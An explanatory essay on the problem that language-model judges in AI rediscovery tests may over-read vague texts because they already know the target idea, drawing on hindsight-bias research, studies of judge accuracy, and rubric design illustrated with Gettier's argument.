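# Using language models to grade rediscovery when the grader already knows the answer

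## What a rediscovery test asks of its grader

A rediscovery test checks whether an AI system can reach an idea that people already have but that the system has not seen. The tester picks the idea, keeps it from the system, and gives the system some of what people knew before it. A grader then reads what the system wrote and decides whether it contains the idea. The test is appealing because other people have already settled whether the idea is any good, which the grader would have to judge if the proposal were new.

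The withheld idea is called the *target idea*, and what the tested system wrote is the *candidate text*. A language model, called a *judge*, now often compares the two. This is a problem because in most cases the judge learned the target idea in training.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI research systems could rediscover the findings of three papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper had found that an AI agent with no built-in planning procedure forms internal plans while solving a box-pushing puzzle. Du and Chung gave several systems that paper's question and the trained agent, but withheld the findings and cut off web access. Before any system ran, they had split the findings into 11 claims, such as that the agent extends its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Each system wrote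 a long report, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether each claim appeared in it. Over the three papers, Du and Chung's own system, Station, recovered an average of 62.7% of the claims, compared with 15.4% for OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2.

Those percentages summarize a language model's verdicts. Such a figure is called a *match rate*, which is the share of candidate texts that the model judges to contain the target idea or, as here, the share of claims that it judges a text to contain.

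### Ways of keeping the idea back

The tester first has to make sure that the system is not simply remembering the discovery. The most radical way is to train a *vintage model*, a language model built from scratch using only text from before a chosen date. The talk *Vintage Large Language Models* gives example dates from 2019 back to 200 AD, and says that it is hard to find enough text and to keep later material out of it.

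*Introducing talkie* (2026) describes a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford suggest asking such models for later work, such as Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography. They report no results of this kind, though another vintage model, GPT-1900, has been tested this way.

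Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction", but they also report contamination in talkie. When a user asks who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie names Franklin Roosevelt and lists New Deal laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Old books come with modern introductions, some files have the wrong date, and the filter that Levine and colleagues built did not catch everything. Present-day models were also used to train talkie to converse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 generated the other side of practice conversations. After its training, an earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in listicles, a modern format.

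An easier way is to leave the model as it is and restrict what it can retrieve. In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) let a system retrieve only papers from before June 2023, had it write a hundred research ideas, and compared them with 27,589 papers from the following two and a half years. This is looser than the strict test, because any later paper could count as a hit. *Reconstruction* (2026) is stricter, since the system sees one paper's bibliography and has to recover that paper's idea. Jiang's model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, had training data up to December 2023, six months past the retrieval cutoff, so it may have read papers from the first half-year of the period it was supposed to anticipate. Jiang describes those six months as a margin against leakage, but they would be one only if the training data ended before the retrieval cutoff.

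The tester can also invent the answer. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contains 22 simulated worlds, each with its own law of motion. In one, attraction decays exponentially with distance. In another, ten invisible particles pull on the visible ones. Over a limited number of rounds, an AI agent places test particles and gets back noisy trajectories. It then submits a law as computer code, with an explanation in plain words. The agent can't look up which law holds in a given world, which makes invented worlds useful for testing judges too. Ideally the law would appear in no textbook, but physics students will have met at least two of these. The exponentially decaying force comes from the Yukawa potential, and another world uses the inverse-square attraction familiar from Coulomb's law.

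In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to erase well-known algorithms from ordinary models, then asked the models to reinvent them. They used *unlearning*, a family of techniques meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The models failed on nearly half of the algorithms. Zhao and colleagues concede that unlearning does not guarantee full removal, so some of the successes may be memory. They also found that stopping a model from writing the algorithm's name, without any unlearning, lowered the recovery rate by 19–39%.

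### Why the grader is a language model

Some ideas require hardly any judgment to grade. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) used simple arithmetic to test whether small language models could discover the number zero, and the answer to a sum is either right or wrong. Ideas expressed in prose are harder to check because the same idea can be worded in many ways. The claim about planning forward from the boxes and backward from the targets might appear as "bidirectional search", as a remark that the two ends of the route grow toward each other, or in jargon that the system made up. A program that searches for a fixed phrase would miss most of these. It would also report a match in a text that quotes the claim in order to deny it.

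Jiang used a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. A program declares a match when the closeness of two texts passes a threshold. The scores clustered between 0.91 and 0.98, so moving the threshold by a few hundredths can change the result substantially. At 0.93 or below, almost every idea matched some paper. At 0.96, the value Jiang settled on, 81% of the retrieval system's ideas matched, compared with 42% of those from a baseline given nothing to read. Jiang also acknowledges that the embedding captures similarity of topic and may miss a method that two texts describe in different terms. This is a serious defect in a rediscovery test, because a text can be on exactly the right topic and lack the idea.

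Experts can read for meaning, but they are slow and expensive. Du and Chung's figures for Station rest on 81 readings of reports of about 8,000 words each: three papers, three runs per paper, three reports per run, and three readings of each report by the judge. The human expert they recruited as a check, an author of the puzzle paper, read six reports.

The tester writes a prompt that contains instructions, the candidate text, and a *reference*, a written statement of the target idea. The model returns a verdict, usually with reasons, and a program collects the verdicts. Du and Chung's judge receives the original paper as well as the list of claims. It must accept paraphrases and copy out the strongest quotation it can find for each claim before scoring the claim 1 or 0. A claim scores 0 if any required component is missing.

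Wiemann and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 instead. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the agent's explanation against a rubric that a person wrote for that world. The rubric narrows the judge's discretion but doesn't remove it. In the world with the fading force, full marks require identifying the exponential suppression and roughly the right range. One model explained the motion by an ordinary power law, with attraction falling off as distance to the power 1.5. The judge gave it 3 on the ground that it had missed the suppression entirely, although the rubric's band from 4 to 6 seems to describe exactly this mistake.

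### The candidate's leak and the judge's leak

Warnings about contamination in these tests usually concern the tested system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists three ways a rediscovered target may already have reached that system, which are the training data, the literature, and the design of the benchmark. Du and Chung discuss the same risk. Their models' training data end between January 2025 and January 2026, and the puzzle paper came out in April 2025, so they cannot rule out that some of the models were trained on its findings. They give two replies, both about the tested system. The first is that neither the rival systems nor direct questions to the models brought out most of the findings. The second, which is stronger, is that recall alone would earn no credit, because a report must also contain experimental evidence.

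A leak in the grader is a separate fault, and it can occur even if the tested system knows nothing of the idea. The grader necessarily has some knowledge of the idea, because the reference states it. But a grader that met the idea in training also has *parametric knowledge* of it, which is knowledge learned in training rather than read in the prompt. This includes the standard arguments, the later vocabulary, and the consequences that people went on to draw. Given a vague sentence that points in roughly the right direction, such a grader can fill in the rest. This is *over-reading*, or crediting a text with an idea that the reader supplies and the text does not state. People are prone to a similar error called *hindsight bias*, in which they see an outcome, once they know it, as having been more likely or more obvious than it was.

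Keeping later text out of the candidate model's training data does not prevent the judge's false matches. Levine and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Suppose such a model exists, with no later text leaked into its training data, and writes a hundred essays on gravitation, none of which states the theory. If the judge has a *false-match rate* of 12%, meaning that it calls 12% of texts lacking the target idea a match, the test will report about twelve rediscoveries. The clean training data arguably makes the error worse, because sceptics have less reason to suspect memory and people will take the matches for discoveries. A modern judge probably also has to interpret the prose of 1911 more than it would a modern report.

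Dates and filters protect the candidate, but checking the judge requires other methods. The tester needs *control texts*, whose correct grades are known in advance, to measure the judge's false-match rate. To learn whether careful people would agree with the judge, the tester needs *blinded grading*, in which the grader is not told some specified fact, such as who wrote the text or what the judge said. Du and Chung's expert was told neither.

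Judges can also show *self-preference*, a tendency to favour their own outputs, or those of related models, more than the quality warrants. This can look like the second leak, but it doesn't depend on knowing the target idea, so it could distort grades even when the idea to be rediscovered is a law of a newly invented world.

### Why philosophy is the hard case

In the sciences, a test can often include a second check besides the judge. Wiemann and colleagues run every submitted law on particles that the agent never saw, and they count a world as solved only if the prediction error is below 10% and the explanation scores at least 9 out of 10. A law that predicts badly therefore fails even if the judge grades its explanation generously. Accurate predictions alone are not enough either. In one world with an unusual, slowly weakening attraction, a model submitted the ordinary inverse-square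 law and predicted the test particles almost perfectly, but it scored 5 out of 10 because it had missed what was unusual about that world.

Philosophy mostly lacks such a check. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a person can have a justified true belief and still not have knowledge. Suppose a vintage model writes that a man may be right, and have good reason for his opinion, and yet owe his being right to luck. A reader who knows Gettier's argument will see it there. But the sentence leaves out Gettier's main point, that the man fails to know, and doesn't mention the definition of knowledge that the argument overturned. No experiment or prediction can settle whether the idea is in the text. Some philosophical results are theorems, such as Gustaf Arrhenius's impossibility results about how to rank populations, and there a proof can at least be right or wrong. In most of philosophy, the judge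 can only interpret the text, and nothing corrects for what the judge brings to that interpretation.

Searches found no published test that withheld a philosophical advance, though one may exist. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* calls for evaluations of philosophical ability in general. The closest measurement of a judge in philosophy is in *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026). For each of 20 concepts, one copy of a language model repeatedly proposed counterexamples to a definition, and another copy repaired the definition. Human experts and a language-model judge both rejected many of the counterexamples, but the judge accepted roughly twice as many as the humans did.

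Drucker and Mahowald withheld no idea from their models, and a judge that is lenient about counterexamples may not be lenient about rediscoveries. Still, a judge that is too lenient does more harm to a rediscovery test than one that is too strict. Most of what researchers have measured about such judges comes from science and question answering, where the right answer is usually on record, so applying those measurements to philosophy is extrapolation.

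## How knowing the answer can change a grade

A grader in a rediscovery test has to report what a text states. Readers usually work out what the writer probably meant and respond to that, because writers leave out what they expect readers to supply. This habit is useful in conversation, but it leads graders to over-read, because they judge what the author meant instead of what the text states.

### How a vague sentence becomes a match

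A grader might ask whether the vintage model had Gettier's idea when it wrote the sentence about a man whose well-founded opinion is right only by luck. The grader has to infer the answer from evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how.

The grader needs a *prior*, p, which is the probability that the author had the idea, as judged before reading the sentence. The grader also needs two *likelihoods*, which are the probabilities that an author would write such a sentence with the idea and without it. Suppose these are 0.3 and 0.2. The numbers are invented, but a small gap is realistic, because plenty of people have remarked on lucky opinions without concluding anything about knowledge. The probability that the author had the idea, given the sentence, is then

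0.3p / (0.3p + 0.2(1 − p)).

If few authors ever reach the idea, a prior of 5% is reasonable, and the sentence raises it only to 0.015 / 0.205, or about 7%. Now suppose that the grader has just read a statement of Gettier's argument, and that having it in mind makes it seem 50% likely that the author was thinking of it too. With that prior, the same sentence raises the probability to 0.15 / 0.25, or 60%. A grader who counts anything above 50% as a match would reject the text in the first case and accept the same text in the second.

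If 5% is the right prior, about 93 of every 100 such sentences come from authors who did not have the idea, and a grader using the higher prior will accept them all. The other seven authors had the idea, but their sentences still don't state it. So even a perfect estimate of what the author had in mind would be the wrong basis for a grade.

Knowing the answer can also distort the likelihoods. Someone who has taught Gettier's paper for years may struggle to think of any other reason to write that sentence, though a moralist warning against pride in one's opinions might easily write it. If the grader puts the chance that someone without the idea would write the sentence at 0.05 instead of 0.2, the probability that the writer had the idea rises from 7% to 24% with the low prior, and from 60% to 86% with the high one.

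Knowing the answer changes the grade little when a text is explicit. Suppose the author adds that such a man does not know, and that knowledge must therefore be more than justified true belief. Someone without the idea would almost never write that. If the probability of writing it is 0.3 with the idea and 0.001 without it, a grader with a prior of 5% arrives at 94% and a grader with a prior of 50% arrives at over 99%, so the two agree. Over-reading is mainly a danger with vague texts, and a system that has failed to find an idea can produce many of them.

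The example also suggests that a judge could over-read an answer even if it had not learned the target idea in training. The reference alone supplies the idea and could raise the judge's prior that the answer contains it. Training might also give the judge material for filling gaps in the answer. Using a judge that had not learned the idea would probably reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### Hindsight and the curse of knowledge in people

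Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing an answer affects people's judgment. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome had occurred. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

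People who were told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False outcomes also had this effect. People falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% in the uninformed group. Being told an outcome also changed which details of the account people thought were relevant. This resembles the distorted likelihoods in the Gettier example.

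Fischhoff's second experiment is closer to what a grader has to do. He asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still overestimated its likelihood. In a third experiment, people who knew the outcome overestimated how much uninformed people had been able to foresee. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found the bias again, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The instruction to disregard the outcome did not remove the bias, which is a reason to doubt that telling a judge in its prompt to ignore outside knowledge will be enough, though models may respond to such instructions differently from people.

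Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named a related problem in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). In their experiments, one group forecast companies' earnings from past information. Other participants, who had seen the actual earnings, had money at stake when they estimated those forecasts. Their estimates leaned toward the actual figures because they could not fully set aside what they knew. When participants traded on their estimates in an experimental market, the bias shrank by about half.

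In her doctoral research at Stanford (1990), Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while listeners tried to name them. The tappers, who heard the melody in their heads as they tapped, expected listeners to recognise about half the songs. Listeners heard only the knocks and recognised 3 of 120, or 2.5%.

A grader who knows the target idea is in a similar position to the tapper, but a worse one. The tapper was at least right about which song it was, while the grader can read the target idea into a text whose author did not have it in mind.

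None of these participants judged whether a piece of prose contained an idea, so applying the results to rediscovery grading is an inference even for human graders. The inference is weaker for language models. They learned from text written by people who knew how things turned out, which is a reason to expect a similar bias, but only tests of the models themselves can show whether they have it.

### Evidence that model judges give too much credit

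In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Every grader had the question, the official marking regulation and a reference answer.

In one question, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the change had not yet appeared in the official gazette. Two of the former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. According to the reference answer, the company has to pay. The decisive rule is Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which stops a company from using its directors' lack of authority against a seller who acted in good faith.

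Three candidates reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section, Section 1023/1. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on these essays, and none consistently gave marks as low as the strict examiner's. The models' apparent leniency can't be counted as error, because the regulation does not cover such answers and two of the three human examiners were lenient too.

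The written justifications are more informative. Akarajaradwong and colleagues looked most closely at Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, and all three named Section 1023/1 when grading all three essays. The prompt told them to cite the decisive sections, and in five of the six justifications printed for two of these essays, the model named the section to point out that the candidate had not. A good grader should notice such a gap, so those five mentions are not evidence that the models supplied what the candidates left out.

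In the sixth justification, by contrast, Claude wrote that the candidate "grounds the answer in good faith under Section 1023/1", and gave the essay a 7. Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro noted that the essay did not cite the section explicitly, so Claude seems to have credited the candidate with the missing rule.

Something similar happened with another of the three essays, which is available in full in an English translation said to preserve the citations. The essay cites only Section 66, on a company's purpose. Yet Claude wrote that it invokes Section 1023, and the other two models wrote that it relies on Sections 1022 and 1023. Those sections cover registration, publication and whether outsiders had notice, all of which the essay discusses, so a lawyer would think of them at once. The judges appear to have read the section numbers into the argument. The strict examiner did the same, writing that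 the candidate "invokes Section 1023 alone". So did Akarajaradwong and colleagues in their own description of the essay, which suggests that people who know the Code well find this hard to avoid.

Another case is closer to a false match. A partner in a grilled-chicken business had bought chicken over the other partners' objections, and the question was whom the supplier could hold liable. Two of the examiners judged that the candidate had reached the wrong conclusion, but all three models judged that it matched the reference answer. Claude described the conclusion as "sufficiently aligned" with that answer. This was the only one of the 15 essays on which the models and these two examiners disagreed about whether the conclusion was correct.

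These are a few slips in a small study that wasn't designed to count them. But they show that a judge given a detailed reference can attribute to a text something it doesn't contain.

In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap between judge and human. They asked language models for two- to four-sentence explanations of Igbo life, such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. A native-speaking linguist and a model judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 1,238 of these answers from 0 to 2 on four criteria. On *epistemic fidelity*, which covers factual accuracy and cultural reliability, the judge's average was 0.574 and the linguist's was 0.054. For GPT-OSS 120B, the largest open model tested, the averages were 1.113 and 0.074.

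The judge gave about ten times as much credit for accuracy as the linguist did, but the two scored the quality of the language similarly. The judge averaged 1.580 for language and the linguist 1.494, and they gave identical language scores to 91% of the answers.

Part of that gap may come from the only human annotator, who was instructed to give the lower score when in doubt. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the judge's errors from this annotator's severity. They don't print the judge's prompt, so it is unclear whether the judge had a correct answer to compare with.

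A more basic reason not to take this as evidence of over-reading is that Gemini 2.0 Flash probably did not know most of what it was grading. When it answered the same questions itself, the linguist gave it an average of only 0.531 for epistemic fidelity and rated 26% of its answers fully correct. A judge can produce false matches by seeing an answer it knows too well where it isn't, or by accepting whatever sounds plausible because it doesn't know the answer. The Igbo result looks more like the second case.

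### Evidence that model judges are too strict

In other studies, model judges mostly made the opposite error. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), Chae, Yeom and colleagues collected questions that people had asked South Korea's National Fire Agency, such as whether an open corridor counts toward a building's floor area, and used the agency's official replies as references. GPT-4o marked each answer 1 if it was factually correct and comprehensive enough compared with the official reply, and 0 otherwise. To check the judge, two of the researchers also graded the answers that GPT-4o itself had written.

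GPT-4o passed answers that the researchers rejected in 0.9% of cases, and rejected answers that they passed in 10.8%. These percentages are shares of all the answers, while a false-match rate is a share of only the answers that should have failed. The researchers rejected 28.0% of the answers, so the false-match rate was 0.9 / 28.0, or about 3.2%, more than three times the 0.9% figure. They accepted 72.0%, so GPT-4o wrongly failed 10.8 / 72.0, or 15%, of the good answers. It was still much more often too strict than too lenient.

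Chae and colleagues also looked at why the judge made errors. Most of the answers it wrongly rejected went into more detail than a brief official reply, and it treated the extra detail as a fault. The answers it wrongly accepted were often generic and left out something specific that the reply required, such as the Ministry of National Defense. A judge in a rediscovery test has to reject generic answers like these.

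It is also doubtful whether GPT-4o knew enough about these regulations to over-read. When it answered the agency's questions without any documents, it passed only 24.5% of its own answers. Its low false-match rate may therefore be weak evidence of how a judge would grade the rediscovery of an idea it has read about many times.

The evidence in Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, is harder to dismiss on those grounds because the questions came from widely used trivia and search collections. A model judge compared each answer with a list of accepted references. Of 624 answers, it wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66.

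Feng and colleagues then tested several graders on fresh answers, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. When the judge gave a right-or-wrong verdict, wrong answers scored an average of 0.027 out of 1, meaning it marked about 3% of them correct. Correct answers lost an average of 0.198, meaning it failed about one in five. When the judge used a five-point scale, wrong answers scored higher, averaging 0.071, and correct answers lost less.

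Much of this strictness would be appropriate in a rediscovery test, though. The human annotators looked up the facts and decided whether each answer was true, while the judge decided whether it matched the references. Most of the judge's strict errors occurred where those references were incomplete, and in one case it scored a correct answer zero because they were out of date. A rediscovery test looks for a particular idea, so the judge should reject a text that states a different one, even if it is true. Only the failures to recognise the same answer in different words would still be errors.

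So the 66 strict errors are weak evidence that judges miss rediscoveries. The small number of lenient errors is better evidence that judges don't always give too much credit, because a modern model probably knows the answers to many of these questions.

### What might explain the disagreement

The studies differ in several ways, so any explanation is tentative, but the kind of task probably matters most. A wrong name or date in a trivia answer leaves little to interpret, so knowing the right one doesn't help a judge find it there. But an argument can be partly present, and a reader who knows the full argument can often infer the rest. The lenient judge in Drucker and Mahowald's study of philosophical counterexamples was also assessing arguments.

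Another difference is how much the reference or rubric leaves to the grader's judgment. In the bar exam, the examiners and the three closely studied models showed similar levels of agreement once Akarajaradwong and colleagues set aside the three essays that omitted Section 1023/1. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. With those essays included, the examiners' alpha was 0.36. The regulation did not specify how much to deduct for an omission, so each grader had to decide.

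A reference that states an idea only in general terms can also lead a grader to give undeserved credit. The sentence about the fortunate man looks like at least a partial match for "luck can undermine knowledge", but it fails if the reference requires a text to conclude that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. An explicit reference makes the error easier to spot but doesn't always prevent it. The reference answer to the grilled-chicken question was explicit about who was liable, and the models still accepted a conclusion that two examiners rejected.

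Length could matter as well, because a long text gives the judge more chances to see a match that isn't there. Suppose a judge reads an 8,000-word report, the length of those in Du and Chung's test, as 80 passages of 100 words, and has a 1% chance of wrongly seeing the target idea in each. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. Real errors would tend to cluster in the same reports, which would lower the figure, and a judge may not read passage by passage. But a false-match rate measured on one-line answers can't be assumed to hold for long reports. Length isn't the whole explanation, since the Igbo answers were only a few sentences long and the judge still graded them generously.

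Because of these differences, a judge that rarely makes lenient errors on trivia could make many more when grading philosophy. The candidate texts are arguments, often long ones, and the target ideas are hard to state precisely enough to leave no room for interpretation.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have varied only whether the judge knew the target idea. The claim that model judges read too much into answers in rediscovery tests is therefore an inference from human psychology and from scattered errors in other kinds of grading.

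Two of these studies address the question indirectly by changing what the judge could consult. Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the reference answer from their three main judges. Agreement among the judges fell from 0.77 to 0.47, and the mark for a single essay moved by as much as 3.5 points. They report how much the judges disagreed but not whether the judges became more generous, and what the judges knew from training stayed the same.

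Feng and colleagues instead gave the judge facts beyond the references. Their grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference, and otherwise consults a short note drawn from Wikipedia. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the judge model can use its own knowledge. FactForm deducted less credit from correct answers than the simple right-or-wrong judge did (0.082 versus 0.198) and gave more to wrong ones (0.073 versus 0.027). Both differences are consistent with extra knowledge making a judge more willing to give credit, but the finer scale may explain the increase for wrong answers. The five-point judge, which had only the references, gave them almost the same credit as FactForm did. Also, FactForm checked whether answers were true, which is different from checking whether a text states a given idea.

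A direct experiment would need two judges that differ only in whether they learned the idea in training. A researcher could train one copy of a model on documents that explain an invented theory, and another copy on similar documents about something else. Both copies would then grade the same texts against the same reference, with some texts stating the theory and others only approaching it. If knowledge from training causes over-reading, the copy that learned the theory should accept more of the texts that only approach it, while the two copies should largely agree on the explicit ones. If both copies accept the texts that only approach the theory equally often, the reference or the model's general leniency is the more likely cause, and finding a judge that wasn't trained on the idea would not help much.

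## Stating the target idea and the levels of credit

Specific instructions limit how much a judge that knows the target idea can read into a text. If a text only has to be related to the idea, a vague one on the right subject can pass without any over-reading, because it is related. To pass a text under a rubric that requires four particular points, the judge has to find all four or read the missing ones into it. Writing the rubric also takes little effort, and the tester can finish it before any system runs.

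### How much credit a rubric gives for coming close

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) used a very loose rubric for a task similar to grading rediscovery. Its system examines a language model's internal activity after the model reads a passage, such as a summary of a bill before the US Congress, and names five concepts that the passage seems to contain. A language-model judge then gives each concept a 1 if it is "related (even partially)" to any of the concepts that people wrote down for the same passage, and a 0 otherwise. For a bill about trans-fat labels, "government regulation" would probably score 1.

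The same paper has a stricter rubric, which scores each concept against the passage itself from 0 to 5. A generic concept such as "legal language" gets 1, because it would fit almost any bill, while "Trans Fat Labeling" gets 4. So a generic concept could get full marks under the other rubric but only 1 out of 5 under this one. Balasubramanian and Feizi also score how well the whole list covers the human concepts. A list that covers all of them gets 1, a list that covers none gets 0, and any other list gets 0.5, whether it covers one concept out of ten or nine.

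*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) tests whether an AI system given 800 wildlife observations, but not told what to look for, can rediscover nine patterns known from ecology, such as the northward movement of monarch butterflies in spring. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives a claim 2 points if it captures the same ecological mechanism as a known pattern. A claim gets 1 point if it captures only part of the pattern, is too vague, or describes a consequence of the pattern, and 0 if it describes something else.

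A pattern counts as discovered if any claim scores at least 1 for it, so although vague claims have their own level, they count as much as exact ones in the final figure. By this standard, the system recovered 8 of the 9 patterns. A run tests 100 hypotheses, and about 73% pass the statistical checks and go to the judge, so a single lenient 1 among some 70 claims is enough to add a pattern to the total. Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha inspected the matches that scored 2 and agreed with the judge on 95% of them. They report no such check of the matches that scored 1, where the judge is most likely to be too lenient.

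Their prompt also forbids the judge from crediting obvious or already known patterns. This is a good rule, but it needs an explicit list, because the nine targets include the autumn fruiting of fungi and monarch migration. In a separate experiment, the same researchers gave the system both as examples of what people already know.

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten inexpensive models to find 95 security flaws that their company's AI system had already found in open-source software. The judge chooses between match, partial, no match and insufficient evidence. For a match, the model's report must identify the same path through the code, the same root cause, the same condition that lets an attacker in, and the same impact. Naming the right file or type of flaw is not enough. The headline figure counts only full matches, and by that measure the best model found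 65 of the 95 flaws.

Whether partial matches count can change the result considerably. In a side experiment, Simecek and colleagues had the judge grade 645 reports that an earlier filter had rejected, and it found 70 matches and 28 partial matches. Counting the partial matches would have raised the number of matches by 40%. Even with a strict definition, the judge may not apply it strictly, and Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that no person has audited the judge.

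The fourth verdict, insufficient evidence, is worth copying. A judge that can answer only yes or no, as in *Reconstruction*, has to give one of those answers even when the text is unclear. A rediscovery test should count unclear texts as non-matches, but a separate label lets the tester see how many there were.

### A formula that gives half marks for vagueness

The practice of splitting a hypothesis into parts and scoring each part goes back at least to Majumder, Surana and colleagues (2024), in *DiscoveryBench*. They took 264 tasks from published research, each with data and a question, and had GPT-4 compare a system's answer with the published finding. GPT-4 first splits both into sub-hypotheses. Each has a context (where the claim holds), variables (what it is about) and a relationship (how the variables are connected). The *hypothesis match score*, or HMS, is

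HMS = ctx_F1 × (1/|M|) × Σ (var_F1 × rel_acc).

M is the set of pairs with matching contexts, where each pair has one sub-hypothesis from the answer and one from the published finding. |M| is the number of pairs, and the sum runs over them. The standard F1 measure combines precision (P), the share of the system's items that were right, with recall (R), the share of the right items that the system offered, and equals 2PR/(P + R). The last term, rel_acc, is 100 if the answer gives the same relationship as the finding, 50 if it gives a broader relationship that includes the right one, and 0 otherwise.

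One of their examples is a finding in two parts. Among men under 20, a product's popularity rises in proportion to age, and among men over 40 it falls with age. Suppose a system answers only that, among men under 20, popularity depends on age. The answer gives one of the two contexts correctly and adds no wrong ones, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and ctx_F1 is about 0.67. The variables match, so var_F1 is 1. The relationship is right but too broad, so rel_acc is 50. The answer scores about 33 out of 100. If the finding had covered only men under 20, the same answer would have scored 50, even though it doesn't say whether popularity rises or falls.

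Half marks of this kind may be easy to get, because many of the questions already supply the context and the variables. One question is how socioeconomic status affects college completion for women compared with men, and the published finding is that the effect is larger for women. Without looking at the data, anyone could answer that the effect differs between women and men, and the judge might well treat that as the broader relationship. Majumder and colleagues found that Llama 3 scored 11.5 when guessing without the data, and between 11.5 and 13.5 with the data but no feedback on its score. They included the guessing condition to measure how much models remember of published work, but credit for broad guesses could explain part of the result.

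The score is reasonable for tracking whether systems are improving. It is less suitable for a rediscovery rate, because an average of 50 could mean that half the answers were exact or that every answer was vague. The GPT-4 prompts also require the judge to use only the information given when it splits up a hypothesis, an instruction that is useful anywhere.

### Writing the rules before grading

The tester should first split the target idea into components, all of which a text must state to pass. It is usually best to have only a few, because each added component makes the judge more likely to fail a text that states the whole idea. If a judge recognises each stated component 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pass 81% (0.95^4) of the texts that state all of a four-component idea, but only 60% (0.95^10) if the idea has ten components.

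If the same judge also marks a missing component as present 30% of the time, a text with none of the four components will almost never pass (0.3^4 is under 1%), but a text that lacks only one will pass about 26% of the time. These figures assume independent errors, which is unlikely in practice because a judge primed to find the idea will tend to mark all its components as present. Even so, the example shows that splitting an idea into components works best against texts that are far from it, so the tester still has to try the judge on near misses.

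The next step is to name the nearest earlier ideas that don't count as the target. Most target ideas improved on an older one, and a system can easily produce the older version instead. For each component, the judge should give no credit for a sentence that someone who had only the older idea could have written.

The judge should also have to copy a passage from the candidate text for each component, as Du and Chung's judge does. A program can then check that the passage occurs in the text, which catches invented quotations. This rule would have helped in the Thai bar exam, where Claude credited an examinee with citing a section that the essay never mentioned, because Claude would have had no such passage to copy. But a judge can also copy a real sentence and read too much into it. A second call to the judge, with only the copied passage and one component, would make that harder because the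 judge could no longer use the rest of the text to guess what the author meant.

Finally, the tester needs a rule for texts that offer several incompatible answers, because a system that lists every possible position will include the right one. Extra claims did not lower the score under the rubric that Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha used, but the F1 term in HMS penalises them. If a system gives one exact answer and three more about the wrong contexts, its precision falls to 0.25 and its score falls from 100 to 40. Simecek and colleagues capped each scan at five findings and reported how many distinct findings a model produced per rediscovered flaw, an average of between three and four.

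For a prose argument, the simplest rule is to grade the position the text endorses. A text that surveys four positions and endorses none doesn't count as stating the target idea, even if one of the four is exactly right. If the task was to brainstorm, the tester can fix the number of answers in advance and report a correct answer as a success within that many tries.

### A philosophical example: Gettier's argument

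In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), Gettier attacked the definition of knowledge under which a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified. But it is true because of the number of coins in his own pocket, which he hasn't counted, so his belief isn't knowledge.

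A reference for this argument could have four components:

1. A person believes something true.
2. The person is justified in believing it.
3. The person nevertheless does not know it.
4. From a case of this kind, the text concludes that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge.

The first three must concern the same belief. The text can use other words, such as "opinion" for belief and "good grounds" for justification. It doesn't need to mention a job or coins, because the second case in Gettier's paper has neither and concerns whether Jones owns a Ford.

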